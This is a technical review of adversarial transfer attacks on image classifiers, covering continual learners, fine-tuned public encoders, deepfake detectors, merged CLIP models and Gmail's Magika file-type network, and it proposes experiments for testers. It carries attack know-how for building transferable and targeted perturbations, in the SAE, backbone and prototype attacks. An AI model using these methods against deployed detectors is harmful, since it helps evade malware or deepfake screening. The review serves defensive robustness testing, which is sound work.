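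Testing the effect of similarity requires keeping the stage number fixed. The tester could train several final versions from version 4, with the same new classes but different learning rates or amounts of replay, so that some stay closer to version 4 than others. If perturbations from version 4 work better on the closer ones, that is much stronger evidence for an effect of similarity than a plot of four successive stages. The runs should have about the same clean accuracy, or else forgetting will differ as well. Repeating the test with several class orders and random seeds would show how much the result depends on each.

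The tester can also check the proposed mechanism image by image:

1. Measure the target's margin *m* on the clean image, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
2. Compute the gradient *h* of that margin with respect to the pixels.
3. Take the old perturbation *δ* and predict the new margin as *m* + Σ *δᵢhᵢ*.
4. Predict an error if the result is below zero, and compare the prediction with the target's actual answer.

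If the predictions are mostly right, the tester can see whether the margins, the steepness of the scores, or the fit between the perturbation and the gradient changed between two targets. If they are mostly wrong, the target's scores are too nonlinear within the budget for this explanation to work. The tester can then repeat the check at a smaller budget, where the scores should be closer to linear.

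## Testing targeted attacks across training stages

Each round of training can shift the class that a targeted attack on a continual learner aims for. Liu and colleagues found that most targeted perturbations made for a network's first version work poorly after the defender updates it. They also designed an attack that stays effective for longer.

### Nine training methods and seven attacks

Liu and colleagues trained networks in ten stages of ten classes each, using CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-100's. The attacker, who holds version 1 and knows all 100 class names, looks for a universal perturbation within a budget of 32/255. The target is always one of the first ten classes, so version 1 has an output for it. The test covered ten target classes for each dataset.

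The attacker computes the perturbation on public images of other classes. For ImageNet-100, these images came from the rest of ImageNet, so they probably resembled the defender's images more closely than those most attackers could obtain.

The nine training methods were plain stage-by-stage training, replay, two methods that use distillation (iCaRL and PodNet), two that correct the classifier's bias towards new classes (WA and BiC), and three that expand the network (DER, MEMO and Foster). For DER, the paper cites a different method with the same initials, but it lists DER among the expanding networks, so it probably means dynamically expandable representation.

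The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over stages (SASR) and then over target classes and training methods. SAE is the new attack.

| Attack | What it relies on | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack (MIFGSM) | Gradients of version 1 | 21.64 | 20.84 |
| UnivIntruder | A public model and the class names | 32.49 | 2.11 |
| AIM | A network trained to generate perturbations | 19.32 | 2.33 |
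| GAKer | The same | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| CGNC | The same | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CleanSheet | General features of the target class | 3.46 | 0.05 |
| SAE | Version 1, a public model and the class names | 50.07 | 29.71 |

### How an update moves the target class

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to old classes drifting during updates. Once the target class has moved, an image needs a perturbation of a different direction and size to reach it. The old perturbation either sends the image to some other class or has no more effect than harmless noise.

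Researchers in continual learning have studied this movement because it also causes forgetting. They often describe a class by its prototype, the average of the network's features for images of that class. *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) notes that updates change the spread of a class's features as well as their average. *Semantic Shift Estimation via Dual-Projection and Classifier Reconstruction for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) separates this shift from the classifier's bias towards new classes, which arises when the classifier trains only on new data.

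Either problem can defeat a targeted attack. Suppose version 1 gives a perturbed image a score of 5 for the target class and 3 for its true class. After an update, those two scores are unchanged, but a new class scores 6, so the model predicts the new class and the attack fails.

Movement of the target class is not enough to defeat the attack either. Let *μ* be the target's prototype on the old version and *z* the features of the perturbed image. If the update moves the prototype by *Δ*(class) and the image by *Δ*(image), the gap between them becomes

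new gap = (*z* − *μ*) + (*Δ*(image) − *Δ*(class))

The attack is at risk of failing only if the perturbed image and the target class move differently, because the gap between them doesn't change when both move by the same amount.

Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, found that images perturbed toward an old class often move with that class when the network is updated. They wanted to track old classes without storing old images. For each old class, they took the 100 new images nearest to its prototype and perturbed them on the old version of the network to bring them closer. They kept the images that the old version now assigned to the class, and used the movement of those images during the update to estimate the movement of the class. On CIFAR-100 split into five stages, the cosine between the estimated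 and true movements averaged around 0.9 at first and about 0.7 at its lowest.

This is evidence against a simple version of the drift account, but the perturbations were tested under easier conditions. Goswami and colleagues made new perturbations for every update, so each had to remain effective through only one, whereas Liu and colleagues need theirs to last through nine. Goswami and colleagues also perturbed each image separately, limited the changes only to the valid range of pixel values, and trained with distillation, which reduces feature drift.

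Liu and colleagues support their account with success rates that fall as the network learns more classes, and with heat maps in which the image regions that favour the target class shrink. Neither can separate drift from a bias towards new classes. A tester can learn more by recording what the updated network answers when the attack fails:

- If it gives the image's true class, the perturbation has lost its force.
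- If it gives another class that version 1 knew, the push still works but misses, as the drift account predicts.
- If it gives a class learned since, the new class may simply have outscored the target. The tester can check by allowing the network to choose only among the original ten classes.

### Why a perturbation tied to meaning lasts longer

A perturbation computed on version 1 alone can raise the target's score by exploiting a quirk of that network, and the next update may remove the quirk. But every version has to recognize bicycles, so a perturbation that adds typical bicycle features, such as wheels and frames, is more likely to keep working.

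In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) introduced UnivIntruder, which gets these features from CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images. CLIP represents pictures and words in the same space, so a photograph of a bicycle lies close to the word "bicycle". UnivIntruder adds one perturbation to many public images. It adjusts the perturbation until CLIP's representation of each image shifts in the direction from the name of the image's class to the name of the target class, and less towards the other class names. It also rotates, rescales and moves the images at random so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Xu and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% against commercial image search engines, without querying them while computing the perturbation.

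SAE adds the leaked version to this method. The perturbation must meet the CLIP objective and also make version 1 classify the image as the target class. SAE also filters out public images that, according to version 1, already resemble the target class, such as a picture of a bicycle on a road when the target is "road". On CIFAR-100, an attack that used only version 1's gradients had an SASR of 21.64%. Adding CLIP raised it to 42.82%, and adding this filter and random changes to the images raised it to 50.07%. Without CLIP, the filter and random changes reached only 23.13%, so most of the gain came from CLIP.

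A comparison with UnivIntruder shows how much the leaked file helps. On CIFAR-100, UnivIntruder did better without the file than the momentum attack did with it, and SAE gained another 17.58 points by using both. On ImageNet-100, UnivIntruder almost always failed, which suggests the leaked file was essential there.

The ImageNet-100 result needs checking, though. UnivIntruder's success rate was 2.11% in this test, but Xu and colleagues report rates of up to 85.1% on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Their figure is a best result, and a continual learner with a clean accuracy of about 60% is a different kind of target, but poor settings could also have caused part of the gap. Liu and colleagues' published code, *SAE*, includes all seven attacks, so readers can check the settings and whether each attack had the same budget.

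A tester could also rerun SAE with only the names of the ten classes that version 1 covers, which are all that most attackers would have. Version 1 has no outputs for the other 90 classes, so their names can help the attacker only through CLIP.

### The gain over the best rival

Liu and colleagues report that SAE scored 31.28 percentage points above the average of its six rivals, but three of those rivals scored below 4% on both datasets. SAE beat the best rival on each dataset by 17.58 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.87 on ImageNet-100.

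Part of this comes from one training method, PodNet, on which SAE's SASR was 85.30% for CIFAR-100 and 83.89% for ImageNet-100. Without PodNet, SAE's averages would be 45.67% and 22.94%, and its lead over the same two rivals would shrink to about 14 and 8 points. PodNet penalizes changes in the network's intermediate layers as well as its final features, which may keep old perturbations effective. The momentum attack also had its best results on PodNet. On CIFAR-100, SAE beat AIM by only one point on Foster and did slightly worse on plain training.

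The averages also include the direct attack on version 1. Leaving it out lowers SAE's average over the two datasets from 39.89% to 35.45%, so SAE must have succeeded about 80% of the time on version 1. Even SAE, the longest-lasting of these attacks, therefore had its success rate fall by more than half, on average, once the defender began updating.

The same calculation gives the six rival attacks an average success rate of only about 26% on version 1. Several apparently never worked well on these networks, so their low rates on later versions are weak evidence about the effect of updates.

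### Results for different target classes

The choice of target class matters about as much as the choice of attack. The table gives SAE's SASR (%) on CIFAR-100 for five of the training methods.

| Target class | Average | Lowest method | Highest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 87.20 | 72.64 | 99.98 |
| Skyscraper | 77.37 | 62.35 | 89.16 |
| Train | 69.86 | 36.24 | 99.82 |
| Palm tree | 65.24 | 13.52 | 99.46 |
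| Table | 52.04 | 24.18 | 88.79 |
| Snake | 39.20 | 14.04 | 79.73 |
| Road | 37.12 | 23.04 | 62.92 |
| Rabbit | 28.03 | 15.40 | 46.96 |
| Shrew | 25.92 | 10.11 | 50.19 |
| Cloud | 18.22 | 3.47 | 36.76 |

Liu and colleagues write that the average exceeds 50% for all targets, but it exceeds 50% for only five of the ten. They may have meant the mean over all ten, which is 50.02%.

They attribute the low success rates for classes such as shrew and cloud to confusing meanings and to the network forgetting old classes, rather than to a weakness in the attack. If forgetting is the cause, clean accuracy on the target class should fall along with the success rate. Similar classes could also lower the rate. CIFAR-100 includes other small furry animals, such as hamsters, mice and squirrels, so a perturbation aimed at the shrew class may make the network predict one of those instead.

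In the tests of smaller budgets, SAE's SASR fell to 54.15% at 16/255. The result at 8/255, the budget Kim and Lee used on CIFAR-100, appears only as a point on a plot. These tests used only the skyscraper, SAE's second-easiest target, so we can't tell from them how well the attack would work with a harder one. For clouds, it rarely worked even with the full budget. A change of 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range, is often visible in smooth areas such as sky, although Liu and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible at every budget.

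They also tried five stages of 20 classes and a schedule that began with 50 classes and added ten at a time. SAE's average there was 76.89%. With fewer versions, though, success on version 1 has more weight in the average. For example, an attack that succeeds 80% of the time on version 1 and 35% of the time on each later version has an SASR of 39.5% over ten versions and 44% over five.

### Why untargeted attacks seem to last longer

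Both studies tested iCaRL on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. Kim and Lee fooled the final version about 70% of the time with untargeted, one-step perturbations generated from version 1. In Liu and colleagues' test, the momentum attack had an SASR of 17.94%. Its average success rate on versions 2 to 10 was therefore between 9% and 20%, depending on how well it did on version 1.

These results are compatible. An image from another class that the network assigns to the target class is also misclassified, so on the same images the untargeted success rate can't be lower than the targeted one. It can be much higher. If a perturbation reduced a network with 100 classes to random guessing, it would succeed 99% of the time as an untargeted attack and 1% as a targeted one. Liu and colleagues write in a footnote that they left out untargeted attacks because a sufficient perturbation can mislead these networks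 anyway.

Targeted attacks also transfer less well than untargeted ones between independently trained networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that targeted attacks transferred much less often, even though it counted an attack as successful if the target class was among the network's top five predictions. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), other networks rarely classified targeted images as the attacker's chosen class. Most targeted images made with fast gradient methods failed even on the network used to make them, so FGSM is unreliable for targeted tests.

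The two continual-learning studies differ in other ways too, and not all of these differences could explain the lower targeted rates.

| | Kim and Lee | Liu and colleagues | Could it explain the lower rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong answer | One chosen class | Yes |
| Perturbation | One per image | One for all images (SAE) | Yes, for SAE |
| Budget on CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 32/255 | No, a larger budget should help |
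| Source | Every earlier version | Version 1 | Only a little, since version 1 also worked well for untargeted attacks |
| Target | Final version | Average over all ten versions | Probably not, since earlier versions are closer to the source |
| Images counted | Those the target gets right when clean | All test images | Unclear |

The goal is the most likely explanation. The momentum attack normally computes a separate perturbation for each image. If Liu and colleagues ran it that way, a universal perturbation can't explain its low rate. For SAE, the goal and the universal perturbation could both matter, and the published results can't separate their effects.

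### An experiment to separate the causes

A tester could train one iCaRL network in ten stages and compute four sets of perturbations on version 1:

| | Separate perturbation for each image | One perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | A | B |
| Targeted | C | D |

All four should use the same budget, number of steps and images. The images should come from the first stage's classes, excluding the target class, and every version should classify them correctly before perturbation. The tester then runs each set through all ten versions and compares how far the success rates fall from version 1. If C falls much faster than A, the goal affects how well the attack keeps working on later versions. If B falls faster than A, and D faster than C, so does the use of a single perturbation.

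Scoring sets C and D a second time, as if they were untargeted, takes little extra work. If the perturbed images rarely produce the target class on version 10, the second score shows whether they still cause other errors or the network classifies them correctly again.

Repeating the experiment at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 would show the effect of the budget. To test the effect of the source, the tester can make new perturbations on version 5, using the same images and target classes as those made on version 1. The tester can then compare the two sets on versions 6 to 10. The experiment needs several target classes because SAE's average ranged from 18% to 87% depending on the target.

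The test also needs random noise at each budget as a control. In the 2016 study, noise never produced the chosen class, so it is unlikely to inflate a targeted score. But noise alone may cause many errors at a budget of 32/255, and an untargeted test without this control would count them as successful attacks.

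## Testing transfer between tasks and training methods

Two networks can share an ancestor without one being a later version of the other. For example, two companies might download the same public network and train it to recognise different things. An attacker could then make perturbations on the public network, or on one company's product, and try them against the other company's product.

The new evidence here comes from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a defender trains an existing network further on new data, and from models merged after fine-tuning. None of these experiments involved training a network in a series of stages, so applying the results to continual learners is an inference.

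### Attacks from a public backbone

The networks usually share a backbone, also called an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. The defender adds a head, one or more layers that turn the features into class scores. They then train either the head alone, with the backbone frozen, or the whole network.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of pet photographs and one of flower photographs. Their four fine-tuning methods combined a one-layer or three-layer head with a frozen or trainable backbone.

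Their attacker always has the public backbone and may also know the target's dataset, the depth of its head, or whether the defender froze the backbone. The attacker guesses whatever is unknown, fine-tunes a proxy from the same backbone, and computes FGSM or PGD perturbations on the proxy. Testing these perturbations on the targets gave about 20,000 comparisons.

Attacks weakened most when the attacker guessed wrong about whether the defender had frozen the backbone. Guessing the wrong dataset had the second-largest effect, and the depth of the head hardly mattered. If the defender had trained only the head, attacks from proxies were nearly as strong as direct attacks. Proxy attacks were much weaker if the defender had trained the whole network, and knowing more about the training then barely helped.

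Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that needs neither a proxy nor labels. It uses PGD to push the image's features away from their original direction, by maximizing

1 − cos( *B*(*x*), *B*(*x′*) )

where *B*(*x*) is the backbone's feature list for image *x*. This backbone attack beat almost all the proxies and came close to a direct attack, even when the defender had trained the whole network.

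When the defender freezes the backbone, it is a better source for transfer attacks than a proxy because the attacker's copy computes exactly the same *B*(*x′*) that the target passes to its head, so only the head is unknown. The backbone is also a better source when the defender has trained every layer, and the reason may be that its weights are closer to the target's. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights of both the target and the proxy a distance *d* from the backbone. If they move in unrelated directions, they end up about 1.4*d* apart, but each is still only *d* from the backbone.

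Arakelyan and colleagues give their success rates only in charts. They say both kinds of attack outperform a strong query-based attack, but they limited that attack to 10 queries per image, while AutoAttack allows the same method up to 5,000, so the comparison with direct attacks is more informative.

Using one backbone, a ResNet-50, they also compared an attacker who had only the backbone's weights with one who knew everything about the target's training except the weights. To imitate the second attacker, they trained two matching sets of classifiers that differed only in batch size, the number of images per weight update, and used one set to craft attacks on the other. The backbone attack did at least as well on average, so they conclude that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else.

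That conclusion needs some care because both sets reportedly came from the same backbone. If the batch size differed only during fine-tuning, the second attacker's proxies also contained the public weights. The experiment would then show that the other facts help an attacker little once it has the weights, but not how much they help without them.

### What survives training on a new task

An attack on a public encoder can lower accuracy on tasks that the attacker never considered. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, tested this before adding their own defence. They used AdvEncoder, an existing attack, with CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 10/255. The table gives the average accuracy of classifiers built on 11 encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the ASR implied by the two accuracies.

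| New task | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Implied ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (same data) | 93.34 | 22.41 | 76 |
| STL10 (similar objects) | 82.63 | 52.03 | 37 |
| Animals | 88.52 | 54.22 | 39 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 63.09 | 33.15 | 47 |
| Traffic signs | 79.18 | 17.22 | 78 |
| House numbers | 66.41 | 13.11 | 80 |

The attack can succeed on a new task even when that task is unlike the old one. It harmed classifiers of traffic signs and house numbers more than classifiers for STL10, whose classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's. The three datasets with the highest ASR consist mostly of small, low-resolution images, so image size may matter more than subject. The low clean accuracy on house numbers suggests that these classifiers kept the encoder frozen.

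Targeted attacks can work too. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker picks one "threat image" and trains a second network to generate perturbations that give any image nearly the same features as the threat image. A classifier built on the encoder then tends to put both images in the same class. With frozen encoders and an attacker using CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on average 93.35% of the time on STL10 and 60.83% on the animal pictures. When the attacker used animal pictures instead, the success rate on that task rose to 97.74%.

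They then let the defender train the encoder as well. For six encoders, the attack still succeeded between 84% and 100% of the time, averaged over three choices of attacker images. They explain that the encoder had nearly finished learning, so its weights barely changed. This agrees with the result for the backbone attack, but it is an easy test of fine-tuning because the only new task was STL10 and the six encoders exclude the three on which the attack with CIFAR-10 images had been weakest when the encoders were frozen. Even so, the attack's success rate on one of the six, ReSSL, fell from 98.93% to 70.65% with those images. Their account of the settings doesn't give a value for ε either, so the rates can't be compared with those in other studies.

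Two of their side experiments are useful for designing a test. Replacing the separate perturbations with a single one for all images lowered the average success rate from over 99.9% to 34.94% on CIFAR-10 and 9.13% on the animals. This supports the suspicion that using one universal perturbation partly explains the low rates in Liu and colleagues' targeted tests, although it doesn't show how fast either kind of perturbation fades after an update. They also compared ways to measure the distance between features. Straight-line distance worked on every encoder, while cosine distance failed completely on some but did better on one, so a tester should try both.

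An attacker with a few labelled examples of the new task can do better than simply disturbing the features. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, studied public encoders for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their method works as follows:

1. Run a few labelled recordings of each class through the public encoder.
2. Rescale the features so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary widely count for less. With so few examples the measured variances are unreliable, so the method first pulls each one towards the average.
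3. Average the rescaled features of each class to get a prototype.
4. Treat a new recording's cosine similarity to each prototype as its score for that class.
5. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss from these scores and take one FGSM step to raise it.

Across three tasks and four encoders, this attack consistently beat attacks that only shift the features. It transferred to private models with either a frozen or a fully trained encoder, without querying them.

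The same approach would help an attacker against a continual learner whose old version has no output for a later class. With a few labelled images of that class, the attacker can build a prototype on the old version and use it to attack the class. A tester who limits each source model to the classes it has learned may therefore underestimate the attacker.

### Which deepfake detectors fool each other

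Fine-tuned networks can share an architecture, pre-training or data, and most studies vary several of these at once. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separated these factors by training 60 detectors of faked face images, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pre-training (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. They fine-tuned every layer of each detector.

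For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 fake images to pass as real, with a budget of 8/255. They used two attacks: AutoAttack without its DLR part, and a Carlini–Wagner attack that averages its gradient over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The second attack continues until the source detector misclassifies the image by a set margin. To measure the effect of sharing one property, they compared pairs of detectors that matched in the other properties. The table gives the resulting rise in ASR, in percentage points.

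| What source and target share | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pre-training | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Deepfakes used for training | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family of architecture only | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The order of importance depends on the attack. A tester who used only AutoAttack would conclude that shared training data hardly matters, but under the other attack it matters almost as much as pre-training.

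Mamede and colleagues take the pre-training result as a sign that fine-tuning does not erase weaknesses learned earlier, but most of this effect cannot come from inherited weights. Their estimate averages 870 matched comparisons, and in 750 of them the source and target have different architectures, so they cannot share weights. Those pairs share only their pre-training data and task. Versions of a continual learner also share weights, and a reader could use the published results for every pair to pick out the detectors that share weights as well.

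Direct attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, but transferred attacks succeeded on average only 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with Carlini–Wagner. Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation from any other detector, made with either attack, fooled the target. By this measure, an average of 96.37% of images were vulnerable. The average was still 64.48% when they excluded every source detector that had the target's architecture or its complete set of training deepfakes.

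They warn that a low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor source rather than a robust target. The higher figures are upper limits, because an attacker doesn't know in advance which perturbation will work. Even under the stricter rule, most targets faced two attacks from each of 30 sources, or 60 attempts per image. Only an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly could come close to these limits.

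For a continual learner, the tester can compute the same upper limit from the grid of sources and targets by checking, for each image, whether a perturbation from at least one old version succeeds. The results for detectors also show why the tester can infer little about an attacker with an old version from a low success rate with a fresh copy or a public network. Mamede and colleagues trained each kind of detector only once, so chance differences between training runs may affect the results for individual pairs.

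### Adversarially trained networks as sources

Some defenders train their networks to resist attack, and one of those networks may leak. *Defense That Attacks* compares such networks with ordinary ones as sources of transfer attacks. It covers 36 architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For the transfer test, the researchers computed perturbations on small networks from four families and tried them on eight larger networks, using both versions of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a momentum attack designed to transfer between architectures.

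The table gives the target's accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The first row averages over all sources and targets. The next three rows pair a small network with a larger one from the same family.

| Source → target | Standard → standard | Robust → standard | Standard → robust | Robust → robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 32.88 | 26.58 | 48.09 | 13.16 |
| DenseNet121 → DenseNet201 | 8.45 | 11.95 | 46.60 | 6.85 |
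| EfficientNet-B0 → B7 | 14.35 | 22.90 | 43.10 | 6.40 |
| ViT-Tiny → ViT-Base | 33.90 | 39.45 | 48.30 | 6.90 |

The robust targets had an average clean accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 78.3% for the standard ones. After adjusting for this difference, perturbations from robust sources fooled robust targets about 80% of the time, compared with about 25% for those from standard sources. Against standard targets, the rates were much closer, at roughly 66% for robust sources and 58% for standard ones. Jiang and Chen also found the adversarially trained source more effective in their ImageNet tests.

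The rows for related networks matter most for continual learning, because two versions of one learner are more alike than a small and a large network from the same family. When the target was a standard network, attacks from the standard source transferred better than those from the robust source in all three rows. The finding that robust sources transfer better on average therefore shouldn't reassure a defender who never uses adversarial training.

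The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that people find meaningful. In their heat maps, a robust network responded to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while a standard network responded to feather texture and background patches. A perturbation that disrupts the shape of a head should reduce the accuracy of any network that relies on head shape. The explanation is plausible, but heat maps for a few images are weak evidence for it.

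*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers another account. It starts from the finding that networks trained on mild adversarial examples make especially good sources, and attributes this to a trade-off between how smooth the source is and how similar its gradients are to the target's. Smoothness makes a perturbation depend less on the exact point where the attacker computed it. But if training changes the gradients too much, the perturbation no longer points in a direction that harms the target. The benefit of smoothness also fits Gubri and colleagues' link between low sharpness and good sources. *Defense That Attacks* used only mild adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255, so its results may not hold for networks with stronger training.

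The attack's perturbation budget, 16/255, was eight times the one used in training. A direct attack at 5/255 had already cut the robust DenseNet201's accuracy to 9.71%, so it had little protection left to lose at 16/255. Within the training budget, robust networks can resist each other's adversarial examples much better, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did against attacks from its independently trained copy. The result is a reason to treat the leak of a robust network as seriously as that of a standard one, but it doesn't justify giving up adversarial training.

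A defender in that position should test the leaked file against its successors at the training budget and at several larger ones. If the next version is also adversarially trained, perturbations from a standard substitute would make it look far safer than it is. Returning to standard training would not solve the problem either, as the second column of the table shows. The file could also help attackers against other organisations' networks, which the defender's test would not reveal.

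### Merged models

Developers sometimes combine several fine-tuned networks into one without further training. The simplest method averages their weights. Another, task arithmetic, starts from the common pre-trained weights *θ*₀ and adds up the changes that each fine-tuning run made:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *λ* Σ (*θₜ* − *θ*₀)

where *θₜ* are the weights after training on task *t* and *λ* sets how much of each change to keep.

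Gangwal and Sharma (2025), in *Merge Now, Regret Later*, tested eight methods of merging networks fine-tuned from CLIP for seven image tasks. Their attacker has either the public CLIP model or one of the merged fine-tuned networks. With their strongest gradient attack, perturbations computed on a task's fine-tuned network changed the merged model's answer on 82% to nearly 100% of that task's images. Perturbations computed on the public model changed it on 37% to 92%.

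They summarize this as a transfer rate over 95% of the direct rate, which hides the difference between the two sources. For the public model, the ratio ranges from 56% on handwritten digits to 194% on textures. It reaches 194% because the direct attack changed only 33% of the public model's answers to texture images, while the same perturbations changed about 63% of the merged models' answers. The separate rates are therefore a better guide than the ratio. Their ASR also includes images that the target had already misclassified.

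The two sources differed most for targeted attacks, which kept on average 0.14% of their direct success from the public model and 80.55% from the fine-tuned network. A common ancestor was therefore not enough for this targeted attack, which used a classification loss. Lei and colleagues' targeted attack did succeed from public encoders, but it matched features to those of a threat image. A tester should try both a classification loss and feature matching before deciding that a public ancestor is harmless.

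Simple averaging produced the merged models that were least accurate and easiest to attack. Gangwal and Sharma suggest that averaging places the merged model's gradient near the centre of the individual networks' gradients. The average cosine between source and target gradients was 0.083 for averaging and 0.009 for the other methods. This fits the ranking but can't explain the high success rates. If the loss were linear, an attack transferred at a cosine of 0.009 would have less than 1% of a direct attack's effect. The attack must therefore depend heavily on how the networks behave away from the original image.

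### What remains to be tested on continual learners

Transfer between stages of one learner is the only kind of transfer that researchers have tested directly on continual learners. Kim and Lee's tests with adversarial training did not show whether leaking a robust old version is more dangerous than leaking a standard one. Liu and colleagues used the public CLIP model to aid their attack, but did not present it as a model from which the target was derived.

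The results for frozen encoders are the most likely to carry over. *Attack On Prompt* (2024) describes a family of continual learners built on a pre-trained vision transformer. For each image, they feed the transformer the image's features along with learned vectors called prompts, which steer its classification. If the transformer stays frozen, every version of the learner contains the same public weights, however many tasks it has learned. But the prompts change what the transformer computes, so an attacker with only the public model can't predict the features exactly, as they could if only the head were new. The paper studies backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, and does not test evasion.

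Transfer is harder to judge for learners that train all their layers. Lei and colleagues' explanation, that the encoder's weights barely move, may hold for one short round of fine-tuning but fail after ten stages. A tester could check this by starting a learner from a public encoder, using that encoder to craft attacks against every version of the learner, and recording how far the weights have moved each time. As a control, the tester could also craft attacks on a second encoder with the same architecture and pre-training data but a different random seed, which would show how much transfer occurs without inherited weights.

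To test the effect of adversarial training, the tester could train two copies of version 4 from the same version 3, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The tester would then train two copies of version 5 from each version 4, again one with each method. Attacks made using each version 4 would be tested on all four copies of version 5. The results would show whether the pattern in *Defense That Attacks* holds between successive versions, and how much it depends on the target being trained directly from the leaked copy.

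## Replacing or updating the exposed network

A defender who learns that a network has leaked can replace it. The attacker can then use the leaked copy only for transfer attacks, and how well these work depends on how the defender made the replacement. The least demanding method is to retrain the same network from a new random start. More demanding methods involve training each version to differ from the last, or changing the network continually without waiting for a leak. A continual learner gets a new version at every stage, so its owner may assume that the next scheduled update will fix the leak.

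### Retraining with a new seed

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, so that the right malware scanner can examine it. Google had published the weights Gmail was using, so anyone could attack the network directly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested how much it would help to replace the network with a private one. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognized, and measured the attack budget in changed bytes. An attack succeeded if the network named the wrong file type, so the success rates do not measure how often malware would get past all of Gmail's checks.

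Direct attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded about 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues then trained new copies with different starting weights and a different order of training data. Attacks computed on one copy succeeded against another only 35% of the time, so changing only the random seed stopped more than half of the attacks.

But an attacker can train extra copies too. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the public code and a large set of similar files, and computed changes that fooled several copies at once. Even one extra copy helped noticeably, and with many copies the success rate approached that of a direct attack. Changes that fool many copies have to exploit something the copies share, and the defender's private copy probably shares it too. An attacker who has the leaked file but no suitable training data can't train these copies, so a new seed is more useful where data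 is scarce, as in medicine.

The byte budget also makes the protection look firmer than it is. A person would notice a badly distorted photograph, but nobody looks at the bytes of a file, so an attacker who fails with ten changes can often make fifty. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the number of bytes as a measure of difficulty. They tried several other ways to make the private network differ from the public one:

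| Change to the private network | Attacker with one copy | Attacker with many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Different architecture | Less successful than with the same architecture | More successful, especially if the copies vary in design |
| Reads different parts of the file | Much less successful | Above 90% success |
| Adversarial training | Fails within the trained budget, nearly always succeeds beyond it | Not tested |
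| Gradients pushed apart from the public network's | Less successful | Much more successful |
| Input scrambled with a secret key | Not reported separately | About 20% success with 50 bytes changed |

Of the first four methods, only adversarial training clearly lowered accuracy on clean files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training attack changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when it changed fifteen.

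Google deployed the last method in Gmail. It scrambles each 16-byte block of the network's input with one round of AES, a standard encryption algorithm, and trains the network on the scrambled blocks. Full AES would turn even a one-bit change into a completely different block, leaving the network few patterns to learn. Accuracy fell as the number of rounds rose. The attacker in this test had trained 512 copies of the network with other keys. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may not have done so through transfer, because random changes also caused errors when they affected enough bytes.

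The key protects the network only while it stays secret. An attacker who steals both the key and the weights can attack directly again, and the defender needs a new key and a newly trained network. Nasr and colleagues also doubt that the method would suit every task. File types differ in obvious ways, so a network can still tell them apart after some scrambling, but subtler patterns might not survive it.

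### Directional and compound transfer

Ding and colleagues consider a defender who deploys a new version of a model each time they notice that someone has stolen the current one. The defender doesn't know how many versions the service will need, and collecting new training data for each is too slow or expensive. One dataset in the paper, of about 10,000 skin images, took 20 years to assemble. The attacker keeps every stolen version.

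Ding and colleagues call transfer from one old version "directional" and transfer from all the old versions together "compound". Both transfer rates count only perturbations that already work on the source. For the compound rate, this means they must work on at least one of the stolen versions.

A small example shows why the compound rate can be high even when every directional rate is low. Suppose each image has two pixels that always have the same brightness, and the classifier's score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ − 1. Each real image then gets the same score from every version whose weights add up to 2, but a perturbed image can get very different scores from different versions. The table shows the scores for the image (0.6, 0.6) with a budget of 0.15, where a positive score is correct.

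| Version | Weights | Original image | Attack from version 1 | Attack from version 2 | Attack from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

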